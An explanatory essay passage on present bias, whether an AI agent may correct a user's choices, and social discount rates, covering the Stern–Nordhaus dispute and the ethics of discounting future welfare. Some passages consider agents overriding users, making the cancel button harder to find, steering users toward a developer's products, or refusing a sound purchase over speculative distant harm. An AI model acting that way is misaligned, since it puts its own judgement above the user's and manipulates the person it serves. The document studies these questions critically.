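Weak demand for commitment fits the poor-foresight account, but it doesn't rule out present bias. The naïve filmgoer sees no need for a commitment because they expect to wait for the last film. Some people who accept a commitment also don't know about their bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe shoppers who buy snacks in small packets when large ones are cheaper. These shoppers may be protecting themselves from overeating, or they may wrongly expect, week after week, not to want many snacks. Similarly,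 people may choose investments that lock money away because these often pay more. By 2015, researchers had evidence that people are partly aware of their bias, but O'Donoghue and Rabin report little success in measuring how aware they are.

An agent therefore can't infer much from a user's silence. A user who never asks for help with saving may not need it, or may not know that they need it. A developer can't assume from this evidence that most users want an agent to hold them to their plans, let alone that they would pay for one.

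### An assistant the user can override

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) used an early simulation to test what a correcting assistant could achieve if the user kept a veto. It adapted the grid of streets and donut shops that Evans and colleagues used. The simulated person likes the vegan restaurant best and donuts second, discounts hyperbolically with k = 7.5 per step, and has asked a self-driving car to go to the restaurant. At each step, the car proposes a move, and the person either allows it or takes a fixed penalty to override it. The person assumes that the car will do as they wish from the next step on. The car knows neither k nor the size of the penalty, and has to infer both from what the person does.

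The result depended on how much effort it took to override the car. When overriding was easy, the person took over every time the shortest route passed the donut shop, and the car couldn't help. When it was hard, the car drove straight past the shop to the restaurant. When it took moderate effort, the person overrode the car's first attempts at the shortest route, and the car then learned to propose a detour that avoided the shop but took two extra steps. The person accepted the detour because saving two steps wasn't worth the effort of taking over.

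The detour is an attractive correction because the car acts before the temptation is close and the person can refuse at any point. But Çelikok and colleagues decided in advance that the restaurant was the right destination and scored the outcomes without discounting. The simulation therefore shows how an assistant could reach a goal that its designers have already declared correct. It also shows how little a veto may protect the user. The person's preferences were the same in all three cases, and only the effort of overriding the car determined where they ate. A developer could make its agent look better at correcting users by making the cancel button harder to find.

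### The case against a true preference

The most serious objection is that there may be no true preference for the AI agent to serve. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and then try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. On their reading, these economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Hunger, tiredness and temptation affect the shell, while the inner agent has consistent preferences that determine what is good for the person. The economists study the shell's psychology in detail but assume the inner agent is rational without giving any psychological account of it.

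In a field experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same time of day. The hour of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices look inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether choosing the healthy snack or the unhealthy one is the mistake.

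Every worker in the example chose a week ahead, so present bias was absent and setting β to 1 changes nothing. The answer still depends on when the worker is asked, which makes the example awkward for the long-run criterion. An agent that treated the after-lunch choice as the considered one would be relying on its designers' view that people think better about food when they aren't hungry. Someone else might say that a hungry person knows better what being hungry next week will be like.

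The same doubt applies to the savings plan. A week before payday, the user doesn't yet feel the loss of the $300. This may make the user clear-headed, or it may make the sacrifice too easy to agree to. The long-run criterion favours the first interpretation because it gives authority to an imagined moment when the user has nothing to lose. Infante and colleagues draw a comparison with a parent who limits a small child's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but doesn't pretend that the child's real desire for a real pleasure is an error. An agent that overrides a user and claims to be following the user's true preferences is making the same kind of judgement less openly.

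They accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and it is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less. Turning down the employer's $75 contribution can be the same kind of mistake. A user who could borrow $300 at 4% could make the retirement payment, spend $300 anyway and still come out $75 ahead in present value. A user who can't borrow has to give up something today, so comparing prices isn't enough to show which choice is better for them.

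*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that correcting preferences can rest on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how a hidden self would reason. This answers the objection that the hidden self is bad psychology, but it doesn't tell an AI agent which preference to change, since a user who always spends on payday is as consistent as one who always saves.

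### A criterion that never overrules choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a more cautious test. Roughly, one option is better for a person than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. The test doesn't require identifying mistakes, and it gives no ranking where choices conflict.

If the employer adds $75, the user schedules the payment a week ahead and cancels it on payday, so neither saving nor spending counts as better. If the employer added $150, saving would be worth 0.7 × $450 = $315 on payday, against $300 for spending. The user would then choose to save whichever day the agent asked, so saving would count as better, but the agent would have no choice to correct.

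The test still has some use for an agent that can create new options. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated filmgoer settles for the film worth 3 only because nobody can guarantee that they will see the film worth 13. They would choose that guarantee if an agent offered it, so by this test the film worth 13 is better for them than the film worth 3. But to keep the guarantee, the agent would have to refuse them the film worth 8 on the third Saturday, and the test doesn't rank the film worth 13 above the film worth 8.

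Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion can't settle every comparison and suggest refining it. Any refinement that ranks more options has to disregard some choices, which again raises the question of who decides which ones. Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions.

### Consent, stated goals and advice

A correcting agent could answer Infante and colleagues by getting the user's consent in advance, so that the user, not the developer, decides which choices to set aside. Instead of refusing payday cancellations, the agent could accept them but release the money a week later. On payday, $300 in a week's time is worth $210 to the user with β = 0.7, less than the $262.50 from saving, so ordinary temptation no longer leads to a cancellation. If the user needs the money for something worth $400 to them,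 such as treatment for a pet, it is worth $280 even after the delay, and they still cancel. The delay therefore stops cancellations caused by present bias while still allowing those made for other reasons, unless the user needs the money that day.

Advance consent mostly comes from people who know they have a problem. A naïve user expects to make every payment, so they have no reason to ask for the delay or object to it. If the developer switches it on by default, most naïve users will probably leave it on, but that is weak evidence that they consent.

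Binding agreements may work even for people who mispredict their own choices. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) model long contracts that repeatedly offer present-biased consumers a choice between cutting back now and consuming more now in return for less later. Consumers always expect to cut back next time but keep choosing to consume more, which postpones the cut until the last period. Consumption is smooth until then, and the longer the contract, the closer consumers come to what they want in the long run.

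*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) shows that people can borrow much as present-biased borrowers do for a different reason. The borrowers in its model have time-consistent preferences, but their patience varies at random from one period to the next. They plan for this and carry out their plans. Lenders offer them much the same terms as present-biased borrowers, with good terms for waiting and poor terms for taking money early. Yet these borrowers often consume too late. An agent that mistook them for present-biased and delayed their spending further would make them worse off.

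Another safeguard is to correct only when the user's choices conflict with a goal they have expressed. The passenger in the simulation had asked to go to the vegan restaurant, so the car wasn't imposing its designers' taste in food. A stated goal shows that the user sees a conflict, but it seldom shows how to resolve it. A user who wants to "save more" hasn't said how much more, or what they would give up for it. People also adopt goals because they sound respectable, and the user who cancels on payday may be dropping a goal they never much wanted.

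The agent could also give advice and leave the decision to the user. This works best for poor foresight, because information can correct it. If the user is about to decline the heating system, the agent can show what they will pay each winter with and without it. If the user then changes their mind, poor foresight was probably at least part of the reason for their first answer. If not, the agent has learned something about their preferences without overruling them. Advice does less for the user who cancels on payday, because they already know about the $75 and want the $300 more.

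Advice also starts to become steering when the agent chooses what to show and when. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies how to guide a present-biased person by adding and removing options. In its example, an engineer with a β of 0.5 plans to skip a laborious evaluation of a product. His team lead removes the shortcut, but he switches to another route that also skips the evaluation. She then adds a first step towards the evaluation that takes little immediate effort, which gets him to start, and he goes on to do all the work. The team lead sets the goal, even though he makes every choice himself. A shopping agent could use the same method to lead a user towards savings or towards its developer's products.

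### Preferences that the agent helps to form

So far we have assumed that the user's preferences, even if they conflict, exist before the agent arrives. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly form their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI systems. A user whose agent has saved for them for five years may come to think of themselves as a saver. The agent would then have changed the preference the user relies on to judge its work.

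Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on this influence. The agent should not set the user's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments, and the user should approve of the result in retrospect. The agent should also limit how far and how fast it shifts the user's preferences, and should not leave the user with more false beliefs than before. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should keep their options open. This last constraint is a reason not to lock money in a retirement account for a user whose instructions depend on when they are given.

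Approval in hindsight is a weak check by itself, because an agent could pass it by turning the same user into either a saver or a contented spender. The limit on how far preferences may shift should catch both, but to apply it the agent needs a baseline, an estimate of how the user's preferences would have developed under some other policy. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open and say that deciding which changes count as improvements takes further value judgements. If a user had delegated their saving since their first job, the agent would have no record of what they wanted before it started.

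## Using a social discount rate: the Ramsey formula and the Stern–Nordhaus dispute

An agent that uses a social discount rate applies the same rate whoever the user is, so it doesn't need to know what the user wanted before the agent arrived. The Ramsey formula for that rate is r = ρ + ηg. The British Treasury's advisers still work through its terms one at a time in their *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*. The best-known dispute over which values to use in the formula began in 2006 and concerned climate change.

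### Deriving the formula

The social discount rate, r, is the smallest percentage return that would make it worthwhile for people to give up a dollar of consumption today for consumption next year.

If the rate of pure time preference (ρ) is 1.5%, a unit of welfare next year counts for 1/1.015, or about 0.985, of a unit today.

Economists usually assume that the welfare an extra dollar brings to someone who consumes C dollars a year is proportional to 1/C^η. If η is 1, the dollar brings twice as much welfare to a person living on $20,000 a year as to a person living on $40,000. If η is 2, it brings four times as much, and if η is 0, it brings the same amount to both.

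Growth then makes next year's dollar less valuable. If everyone consumes 2% more next year and η is 2, an extra dollar will bring 1/1.02², or about 0.961, of the welfare it brings now. Multiplying 0.961 by 0.985 gives 0.947, so a dollar next year is worth about 94.7 cents today. In general,

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η

where g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. When the rates are small, this is very close to

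r = ρ + ηg

The exact version gives 5.6% in the example, and the short one gives 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%.

The most straightforward of the three terms is g, because it is a forecast. It can be negative, in which case an extra dollar is worth more later than now. It may also depend on the decision. Severe warming could slow growth, and if it does, nobody can forecast g before deciding what to do about warming.

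The rate of pure time preference can be an ethical judgement about how much later welfare counts, an estimate of the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it, or a description of how impatient people are. These three interpretations can give very different values.

The term η causes the most confusion. As an ethical judgement, it measures how much people should sacrifice for equality. With η at 1, it is worth taking a dollar from someone living on $40,000 if at least 50 cents reaches someone living on $20,000. With η at 2, 25 cents is enough. Economists also estimate η from behaviour, for instance from how progressive a country's income tax is or how evenly households spread their spending over time. Several kinds of British evidence point to a value of about 1.5.

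The parameter η usually has to describe attitudes to risk as well. Quiggin (2006), in *Stern and the critics on discounting*, stresses that the standard model uses a single function to describe how people weigh different dates, incomes and chances. One η therefore can't describe someone who hates inequality but doesn't mind gambling.

### The Stern Review

Nicholas Stern, then head of Britain's Government Economic Service, led a review of the economics of climate change that the government published in 2006. Stern's team concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of global output every year, and perhaps 20% or more. They recommended large, immediate cuts in emissions, at a cost of about 1% of global output a year.

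The Stern Review held that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person is born. The next section covers the philosophical arguments for and against this view. The Review accepted only one reason for a positive ρ, the possibility that humanity might die out, and set ρ at 0.1% a year to account for it. That annual risk implies an almost 10% chance of extinction within a century.

The Stern Review set η at 1, which means that losing 1% of consumption is equally bad for rich and poor people, and projected that consumption per person would grow by about 1.3% a year. The resulting discount rate is 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. At that rate, $1 million of damage in 100 years has a present value of about $249,000.

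Stern's position is strongest when one considers who bears the damage. At a rate of 5.5%, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as only about $4,700 today, so a government using that rate would refuse to spend $5,000 now to spare people that damage. Stern can defend some discounting because those people will probably be richer, but the term ηg already allows for that. Discounting them further because they are born later would need a separate justification.

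A low rate also explains the Stern Review's high cost estimates. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, examined one of the Review's more pessimistic scenarios. Its average losses were below 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, yet the Review summarised them as a loss of 14.4% a year starting now. The Review had converted the uneven losses into a constant percentage loss that would reduce total welfare by the same amount. With ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, the years before 2200 carry only about 18% of the total weight if population stays constant, so the small losses of the first two centuries have little effect on the average.

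### Fitting the formula to the market

Nordhaus agreed with Stern that emissions should cost more, but disputed how much more and how soon. He thought Stern's case for drastic immediate cuts came from the discount rate, not from any new science or economics.

Nordhaus objects to Stern's rate on the basis of two quantities that economists can observe, the return on capital and the growth of consumption. If capital earns 5% a year after inflation and consumption grows by 2%, the Ramsey formula becomes 5% = ρ + η × 2%. Setting ρ at 3% and η at 1 satisfies the equation, as does setting ρ at 0 and η at 2.5. With the same growth, Stern's values give only 2.1%. Nordhaus concludes that ρ and η can't be chosen independently in a realistic model.

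The Ramsey formula should give a rate equal to the return on capital only if people already save the right amount. Suppose a dollar invested today earns 5%, but under the formula society needs only 2.1% to make waiting worthwhile. Society should then save more until the two rates meet. When they don't match, either the ethical values in the formula are wrong or the world saves far too little. Nordhaus draws the first conclusion, while someone convinced by Stern's ethics could draw the second.

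In his 2006 paper, Nordhaus used an η of 1 and a ρ that began at 3% and fell slowly to about 1% over 300 years. In the model he published soon afterwards, he lowered ρ to 1.5% and raised η to 2. With growth of about 2%, these values give a discount rate of 5.5%, which is again close to his estimate of the return on capital.

| Parameters | ρ | η | g | r | $1 million in 100 years | The heating system's $20,000 in 100 years |
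|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 | $4,980 |
| Nordhaus, 2006 | 3% | 1 | 2% | 5% | $7,600 | $152 |
| Nordhaus, later | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 | $95 |

The dispute is only partly about whether future generations count equally. Of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's later one, ρ accounts for 1.4, and Nordhaus's higher η and faster expected growth account for the other 2.7. Raising Stern's ρ to 1.5% and changing nothing else would reduce the present value of the $1 million from $249,000 to about $63,000, which is still more than 13 times Nordhaus's figure.

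### The model runs

Nordhaus used DICE, his model of the world economy and climate, to test how much the parameters mattered. DICE finds the path of investment and emissions cuts that maximizes discounted welfare. It also calculates the best carbon price, at which cutting another ton of emissions costs as much as the damage it prevents. The prices below are per ton of carbon, which corresponds to about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide.

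With Nordhaus's own parameters, the optimal carbon price was $17.12 in 2005, rising to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100. The optimal policy cut emissions by 6% at first and by 25% at the end of the century. Nordhaus calls this gradual tightening the climate-policy ramp. He argues that while societies are relatively poor, investments in machinery, education and research (including research on clean technology) earn more than steep emissions cuts, and that richer societies can afford to cut faster later.

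Nordhaus then changed ρ to 0.1% and kept everything else the same. The carbon price for 2005 jumped to $159, and the best policy cut emissions by half as early as 2015. That price was about half the $311 that Stern's team had recommended using a different model.

In the last run, Nordhaus kept ρ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25 to make the model match observed saving and returns again. The price fell back to $19.55, so he had accepted almost all of Stern's view that future welfare matters equally and still arrived at nearly the same policy as before. If a developer tells an agent only to treat future people as equals, the agent could therefore still use either a very low rate or a high one.

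Assumptions about disasters also mattered. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, reports further figures that Nordhaus had given him. With Stern's ρ and a somewhat more alarming worst case, DICE produced a carbon price of $400, higher than Stern's own. When the discount rate is low, the carbon price is very sensitive to what the modeller assumes about distant disasters.

### A wrinkle in the year 2200

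Nordhaus illustrates this sensitivity in the 2006 paper with a thought experiment in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will permanently reduce world output by 0.01% from 2200. Under Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle today, which Nordhaus calls absurd.

The 15% is hard to reproduce. With ρ at 0.1%, the years from 2200 onwards together carry as much weight as about 824 present years. With η at 1, losing 0.01% of consumption in each of those years is as bad as giving up about 8% of one year's consumption now. A growing population would raise the figure, because more people would bear the loss. In the version published in 2007, Nordhaus changed the yearly loss to 0.1% and the justified sacrifice to 56% of a year's consumption, which does follow from Stern's parameters, even with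 a constant population.

The payment is startling in every version, but the low ρ isn't the only cause. Stern forecast that consumption per person would rise from about $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200. With η at 1, a loss of 0.01% counts equally at both levels. If η were 2 and ρ stayed at 0.1%, the justified payment for the original wrinkle would fall from about 8% of a year's consumption to about 0.05%. Nordhaus notes that the higher η in his last model run avoids the problem. The wrinkle is therefore good evidence against combining a tiny ρ with an η of 1 when losses last for ever, but not against a tiny ρ as such.

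He adds that a near-zero rate puts decisions on a "hair-trigger". If the wrinkle had only a 10% chance of appearing, Stern's parameters would still justify paying nearly 2% of a year's income, about $1 trillion, to rule it out. Moving its start to 2400 would make little difference, since another 200 years of discounting at 0.1% reduces its weight by only 18%. With conventional rates, the justified payment would be about 0.0002% of a year's income. Under Stern's parameters, a slight change in the estimated odds could therefore shift enormous sums today, even though scientists will probably revise the estimate many times before 2200. Nordhaus also imagines governments with very low discount rates starting wars to prevent a rival from acquiring nuclear weapons a century later.

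An agent with the same parameters could have a similar problem on a smaller scale. It might turn down a sound purchase because of a speculative harm several centuries away, then change its decision when a new forecast came out.

### How much people would have to save

Dasgupta accepts Stern's ρ of 0.1% but objects to setting η at 1. He thinks this choice reflects little concern for inequality, because it implies that people today should make large sacrifices for descendants who will probably be much better off.

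He shows this with a simple economy in which investment always earns 4% and there is no uncertainty. Under the Ramsey formula, people there should keep saving more until 4% = 0.1% + 1 × g, so consumption grows by 3.9% a year. Growth comes only from reinvested income. Reinvesting all of it would produce 4% growth, so 3.9% growth requires reinvesting 3.9/4, or 97.5%, which leaves people 2.5% of what they produce to live on. Britain at the time was saving about 15%.

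Raising η makes the result less extreme. If η is 2, consumption should grow by 1.95% a year and people should save about 49% of their income. If η is 3, they should save about 33%.

In *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Smith distinguishes Dasgupta's version of this criticism from that of the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman. Dasgupta says that such saving would be wrong, whereas Weitzman says that it doesn't match what people do. Stern could answer Weitzman by saying that people ought to save more than they do, but that answer doesn't work against Dasgupta, who is also making an ethical claim.

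Stern objected that Dasgupta's economy is very artificial, and he had a point. In most economic models, returns fall as capital accumulates, and technology produces growth even if nobody saves more. Suppose capital receives 30% of income and wears out at 5% a year, and technology raises consumption by 1.3% a year. With Stern's ρ and η, the best long-run saving rate, including replacement of worn-out capital, is about 30% of output. With a discount rate of 5.5%, it is 18%. A rate of 30% is high, but some countries have reached it.

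The simple economy still makes it easy to see the effect of η, which is hard to see in a model as large as DICE. Even in DICE, adopting Stern's ρ nearly doubled the world's net saving rate and reduced consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. Nordhaus asks which countries would have to give up that consumption.

A higher η can justify doing more about climate change because, as Dasgupta points out, η also affects how much weight the worst outcomes receive. Suppose there is a 90% chance that consumption grows by 1.3% a year for the next century and a 10% chance that it shrinks by 1% a year. With ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, preventing $1 million of damage 100 years from now is worth about $471,000 today. Raising η to 2 increases this to about $744,000, because in the bad case the damage would fall on people poorer than we are. If the 1.3% growth were certain, the same change would reduce the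 value from $249,000 to about $70,000. Dasgupta criticises Stern's team for not testing how their recommendations changed with η.

### What the money could earn elsewhere

The argument for a market rate that depends least on ethics is based on opportunity cost, the value of the next best use of the money. Suppose a project costs $100,000 today and prevents $1 million of damage in 100 years. At Stern's 1.4%, that benefit has a present value of $249,000, so the project looks worthwhile. But $100,000 invested at 5.5% for a century grows to about $21 million. The people harmed could receive that money, repair the damage and have about $20 million left.

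Someone who gives future welfare the same weight as present welfare should also prefer the investment, so the argument doesn't require a positive ρ. It works only if the investment keeps earning 5.5% for a century, the proceeds reach the people who suffer the damage, and money can make up for the harm. The last condition can hold for a flooded house, which can be rebuilt, but not for a person who drowns.

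In the heating case, the better system costs the user about $705 more than its savings are worth at 4%, and it spares other people $20,000 of damage in 100 years. If the user instead bought the ordinary system and put the $705 aside for those people in the account that pays 4%, the money would grow to about $35,600 by then, which would do more for them than the better system. But someone would have to set up the fund, leave it alone for 100 years and find the right people to pay.

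Supporters of a low social rate account for opportunity cost by keeping the discount rate at 1.4% and counting each dollar taken from investment as costing more than a dollar. Suppose the money for the $100,000 project would otherwise have earned 5.5% a year for 20 years before someone spent it. Each dollar would have grown to $2.92, which is worth $2.21 today at 1.4%. The project then costs about $221,000 and still passes, because its benefit is worth $249,000. If people would otherwise have spent the money on holidays, the project costs just $100,000. Part of the dispute is therefore a factual question about what people would otherwise have done with the money.

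One could also apply a low rate to climate policy and leave everything else at the market rate. Nordhaus regards this as a roundabout way of deciding to limit warming. If that is the aim, he argues, governments should set the limit directly, which would be cheaper and more honest. Similarly, a user who wants to keep their emissions down could give an agent a yearly limit instead of a special discount rate, and the limit would be easier to check.

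### Objections to the market rate

Nordhaus's method has a democratic appeal because it relies on what millions of people do with their money rather than on what a few philosophers or officials think is right. But people who will be born in 2100 can't lend or borrow now, so interest rates don't reflect what they would pay to avoid climate damage. The philosopher John Broome adds that democracy involves debate and voting as well as buying and selling.

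The choices people make in markets are mostly about their own futures, so borrowing at 8% to buy a car doesn't show how much the borrower thinks a stranger's future should count.

Market returns also leave out harm to third parties. A coal plant may earn its owners 6% a year while its emissions do damage worth more than those earnings, which makes its return to society negative. If many investments are like this, the average market return overstates what society gains from investing. This is a particular problem for climate policy, which is needed because emissions are unpriced.

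Returns also include a reward for risk. Shares pay more than safe bonds on average because they can fall sharply, often just when people are losing their jobs. A project that does most good in hard times works like insurance, and people accept low returns on insurance. If the benefits of cutting emissions are largest in futures where warming has made people poor, the average return on capital is too high a rate for it. If they are largest when economies have boomed and there is more for warming to damage, a higher rate makes sense. Nordhaus acknowledges that a realistic analysis would allow for taxes, uncertainty and risk premiums, but he leaves them out of his comparison.

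Even a perfect measure of the market return wouldn't determine ρ and η, because many pairs of values fit the same return. The choice of pair matters whenever growth changes. When growth is 2%, a ρ of 3% with an η of 1 gives a discount rate of 5%, and so does a ρ of 0 with an η of 2.5. If growth stops, the first pair gives a rate of 3% and the second gives zero.

Setting η is also an ethical choice with consequences outside climate policy. By the same reasoning, anyone who uses an η of 2 to discount benefits to richer descendants should count a dollar as worth 100 times as much to one person as to another with ten times the income. Few governments spend money on that basis, and few users would expect a shopping agent to. A critic can say that Nordhaus applies a strong concern for equality only where it reduces what the present owes the future.

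Stern could be accused of similar picking and choosing. His team took ρ from moral philosophy but justified η partly by estimates of how consumers behave. In the 1970s, Stern inferred an η of about 2 from British income tax rates. With that value and his own ρ and growth forecast, the discount rate would have been 2.7%, and the $1 million of damage would have been worth about $70,000.

Rejecting market rates also doesn't commit anyone to Stern's ethics. Nordhaus mentions a rule that each generation should leave at least as much capital as it inherited, counting nature and knowledge as capital. Many discount rates are compatible with that rule. Another rule would do the most for the poorest generation. Under that rule, if growth continues, the present generation is the poorest and should consume more.

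### What each side would tell an agent

Under Stern's approach, the agent's developer would choose ρ and η on ethical grounds, combine them with a growth forecast and apply the resulting rate regardless of the interest rate the user's bank pays. At 1.4%, the heating system's 20 years of savings are worth about $8,670 and the avoided damage about $4,980. The total of $13,650 is well above the better system's extra cost of $7,500, and the savings alone exceed that cost, so the agent orders the better system whether or not it counts the damage.

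Under Nordhaus's approach, the agent would use the rate the money could earn elsewhere. For a user whose savings earn 4%, the better system's benefits are worth $6,795 plus $396, or $7,191. That is about $309 too little, so the agent turns it down. At 5.5%, the benefits would be worth about $6,070, but that rate is an estimate for the whole economy, and this user may not be able to earn it. For a user with credit card debt, the rate would be the card's 22%. A company should compare a project with others that carry similar risks. The opportunity-cost argument therefore gives an agent a method for finding a rate, which will differ between principals.

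Stern's rate causes trouble if the agent applies it to a user's whole budget. With the account paying 4%, a dollar saved for a year becomes $1.04, which is worth about $1.026 today when discounted at 1.4%. Every dollar would seem better saved than spent, so the agent would keep moving the user's grocery money into the account. Dasgupta identified the same problem of excessive saving for a whole economy.

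The mistake is using society's growth forecast for one person. When the user spends less now and more later, their consumption grows faster, so their discount rate should rise. With Stern's ρ and η, the agent should stop adding to savings once the user's spending is on course to grow by 3.9% a year. If η is 2, it should stop when that growth reaches about 2%. For a user who is about to retire and expects to spend 2% less each year, the rate is −1.9% with Stern's parameters, so the agent should value a dollar later more than a dollar now.

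Nordhaus's approach has a problem with the damage to other people. It discounts their $20,000 in damage to $396 because $396 would grow to $20,000 in 100 years at 4%. But when the agent turns down the better heating system, the $7,500 stays in the user's account. The people who suffer the damage will receive nothing unless the user sets some of that money aside for them.

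## Should future welfare count for less? The arguments and official practice

The people who would suffer the heating system's damage in 100 years have no say in the decision, so someone else has to decide how much their welfare counts. There is no single social discount rate that an agent could be told to use. Economists and philosophers have come fairly close to agreeing on a range, closer than governments have, but they do so for different reasons and remain split over pure time preference (ρ).

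### The case for zero

The case for setting ρ at zero is that a date has no moral importance in itself. The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when people live can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey agreed in 1928, calling the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood. A child who steps on it in 100 years is hurt as badly as a child who steps on it tomorrow. But if ρ is 3%, the later injury counts for only about a twentieth as much, and one injury today outweighs 2.6 million injuries 500 years from now. At the same rate, a planner in 1826 would have counted one person then living as much as 369 people living in 2026, a weighting that few people alive today would accept.

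Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen examined the usual reasons for discounting in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992): later effects are often less certain, later people are often richer, and money can earn a return in the meantime. These can all matter, but none is the passage of time itself, and they don't grow by a fixed percentage each year. A leak from buried nuclear waste isn't 3% less likely or 3% less harmful for each year further in the future it happens. Parfit and Cowen would have a planner estimate each factor separately and then give everyone's welfare equal weight.

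Anyone who accepts Sidgwick's impartial point of view will find their argument hard to reject. Most defenders of a positive ρ therefore argue either that impartiality is too demanding or that people are permitted to favour those close to them.

### What equal weight would demand

If the future has no end and ρ is zero, total welfare is infinite under most policies, so they can't be compared by their totals. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that anyone whose ranking of endless consumption streams meets a few seemingly mild conditions must be at least slightly impatient.

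Kenneth Arrow turned this into a moral objection. Suppose one generation can make every later generation very slightly better off, forever, by giving up some of its income. If ρ is zero, the endless small gains add up to more than any loss, so however much the generation gives up, short of everything, it ought to give up more. A positive ρ limits how much it ought to give up. At a ρ of 1%, all future years together weigh about as much as 100 present years, and at 0.1%, about as much as 1,000. Sacrificing one unit of welfare to gain 0.005 units in every later year is therefore worthwhile only if ρ is below 0.5%.

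Parfit and Cowen reply that if morality can't demand such sacrifices, the remedy is to limit them. A society could decide that no generation has to give up more than a certain share of its income. Raising ρ also lowers the weight of distant harms that would cost almost nothing to prevent.

A modest ρ doesn't reduce the sacrifice by much. In the simple economy that Dasgupta used against Stern, where investment always earns 4%, people with an η of 1 should save all their income if ρ is zero and 75% of it if ρ is 1%. Saving would fall to the 15% that Britain actually saved only if ρ were 3.4%. The welfare of someone alive in 100 years would then count for about 3.5% as much as a present person's. An η of 2 halves the required saving without discounting anyone's welfare because of when they live, so the saving argument is a stronger objection to an η of 1 than to a ρ of zero.

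### The chance that nobody will be there

Stern set ρ above zero only because humanity might die out. A constant yearly risk of extinction also deals with Koopmans's problem of infinite totals, because it makes the expected length of the future finite.

Sidgwick could have accepted this, though, because it is a forecast and doesn't imply that people alive in 2126 matter less. It also supports only a low discount rate. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would mean a 63% chance of extinction within a century, far more than most people who use discount rates believe. And a constant rate can't account for a policy that changes the risk. An agent helping a government plan for pandemics would have to estimate how much each option reduces the risk of extinction, and leave that risk out of its discount rate.

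### Partiality towards those who are closer

Most people think parents are right to feed their own children before other people's. If we may care less about people who are more distant from us in a family or community, we may also care less about more distant generations. If concern halves with each 25-year generation, ρ is about 2.8% a year.

Parfit had two objections to this reasoning. First, he thought concern for distant people should stop falling at some level above zero. If that level is a tenth of the concern people have for their contemporaries, on these figures concern reaches it after about 83 years, and ρ is zero from then on. Second, he thought partiality is easier to justify for benefits than for serious harms. A government may spend more on hospitals for its own citizens than on hospitals for foreigners, but if it tests a nuclear weapon, it must not give foreign deaths from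 fallout less weight than deaths at home.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines the argument in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), which uses δ for ρ. He answers Parfit's objections but finds other limits to what he calls discounting for kinship. He argues that these limits largely disappear when the global community as a whole makes the decision.

The choice of decision-maker matters when welfare is discounted by closeness. A single country that discounts its descendants' welfare this way must also decide how much less to count foreigners alive today, some of whom may be more distant from its citizens than those citizens' great-grandchildren are. When everyone alive decides together, there are no living outsiders, so only future people are distant.

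An agent buying a heating system acts for one user, so it can't use the global version of the argument. Nearly all the people its choice would harm, whether tomorrow or in 100 years, are strangers to the user. Partiality might justify giving these strangers less weight than the user's family, but it doesn't justify giving later strangers less weight than present ones. The heating system's effect on them is also a harm, and Parfit thought partiality was weakest in cases of harm.

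### What experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked more than 200 academics who had published on social discounting what rate they would recommend. The median answer was 2% and the mean 2.3%. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 10%. More than three-quarters said they could accept 2%, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

This is much closer agreement than Weitzman found in a study published in 2001, when he asked over 2,000 economists what interest rate to use for climate policy. Their answers ran from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%. The answers didn't show whether people were making a moral judgement or forecasting returns. Drupp and colleagues asked about each part of the rate separately.

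The most common answer for ρ was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. A minority who favoured large values raised the mean. In 2014, the UN's climate panel had reported a broad consensus for a pure time preference at or near zero, but Drupp and colleagues say they can't confirm it.

Most of the experts also didn't follow the Ramsey formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values for ρ, η and growth into it, the result often differed widely from the rate that expert recommended. In their comments, experts explained that the formula leaves out uncertainty, the rising value of things that become scarcer, such as natural landscapes, and other ideas of fairness between generations. On average they gave ethics more weight than market returns, but most wanted the rate to reflect both.

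The same four researchers later surveyed philosophers and found that philosophers' and economists' recommendations lead to similar climate policies (*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, 2023).

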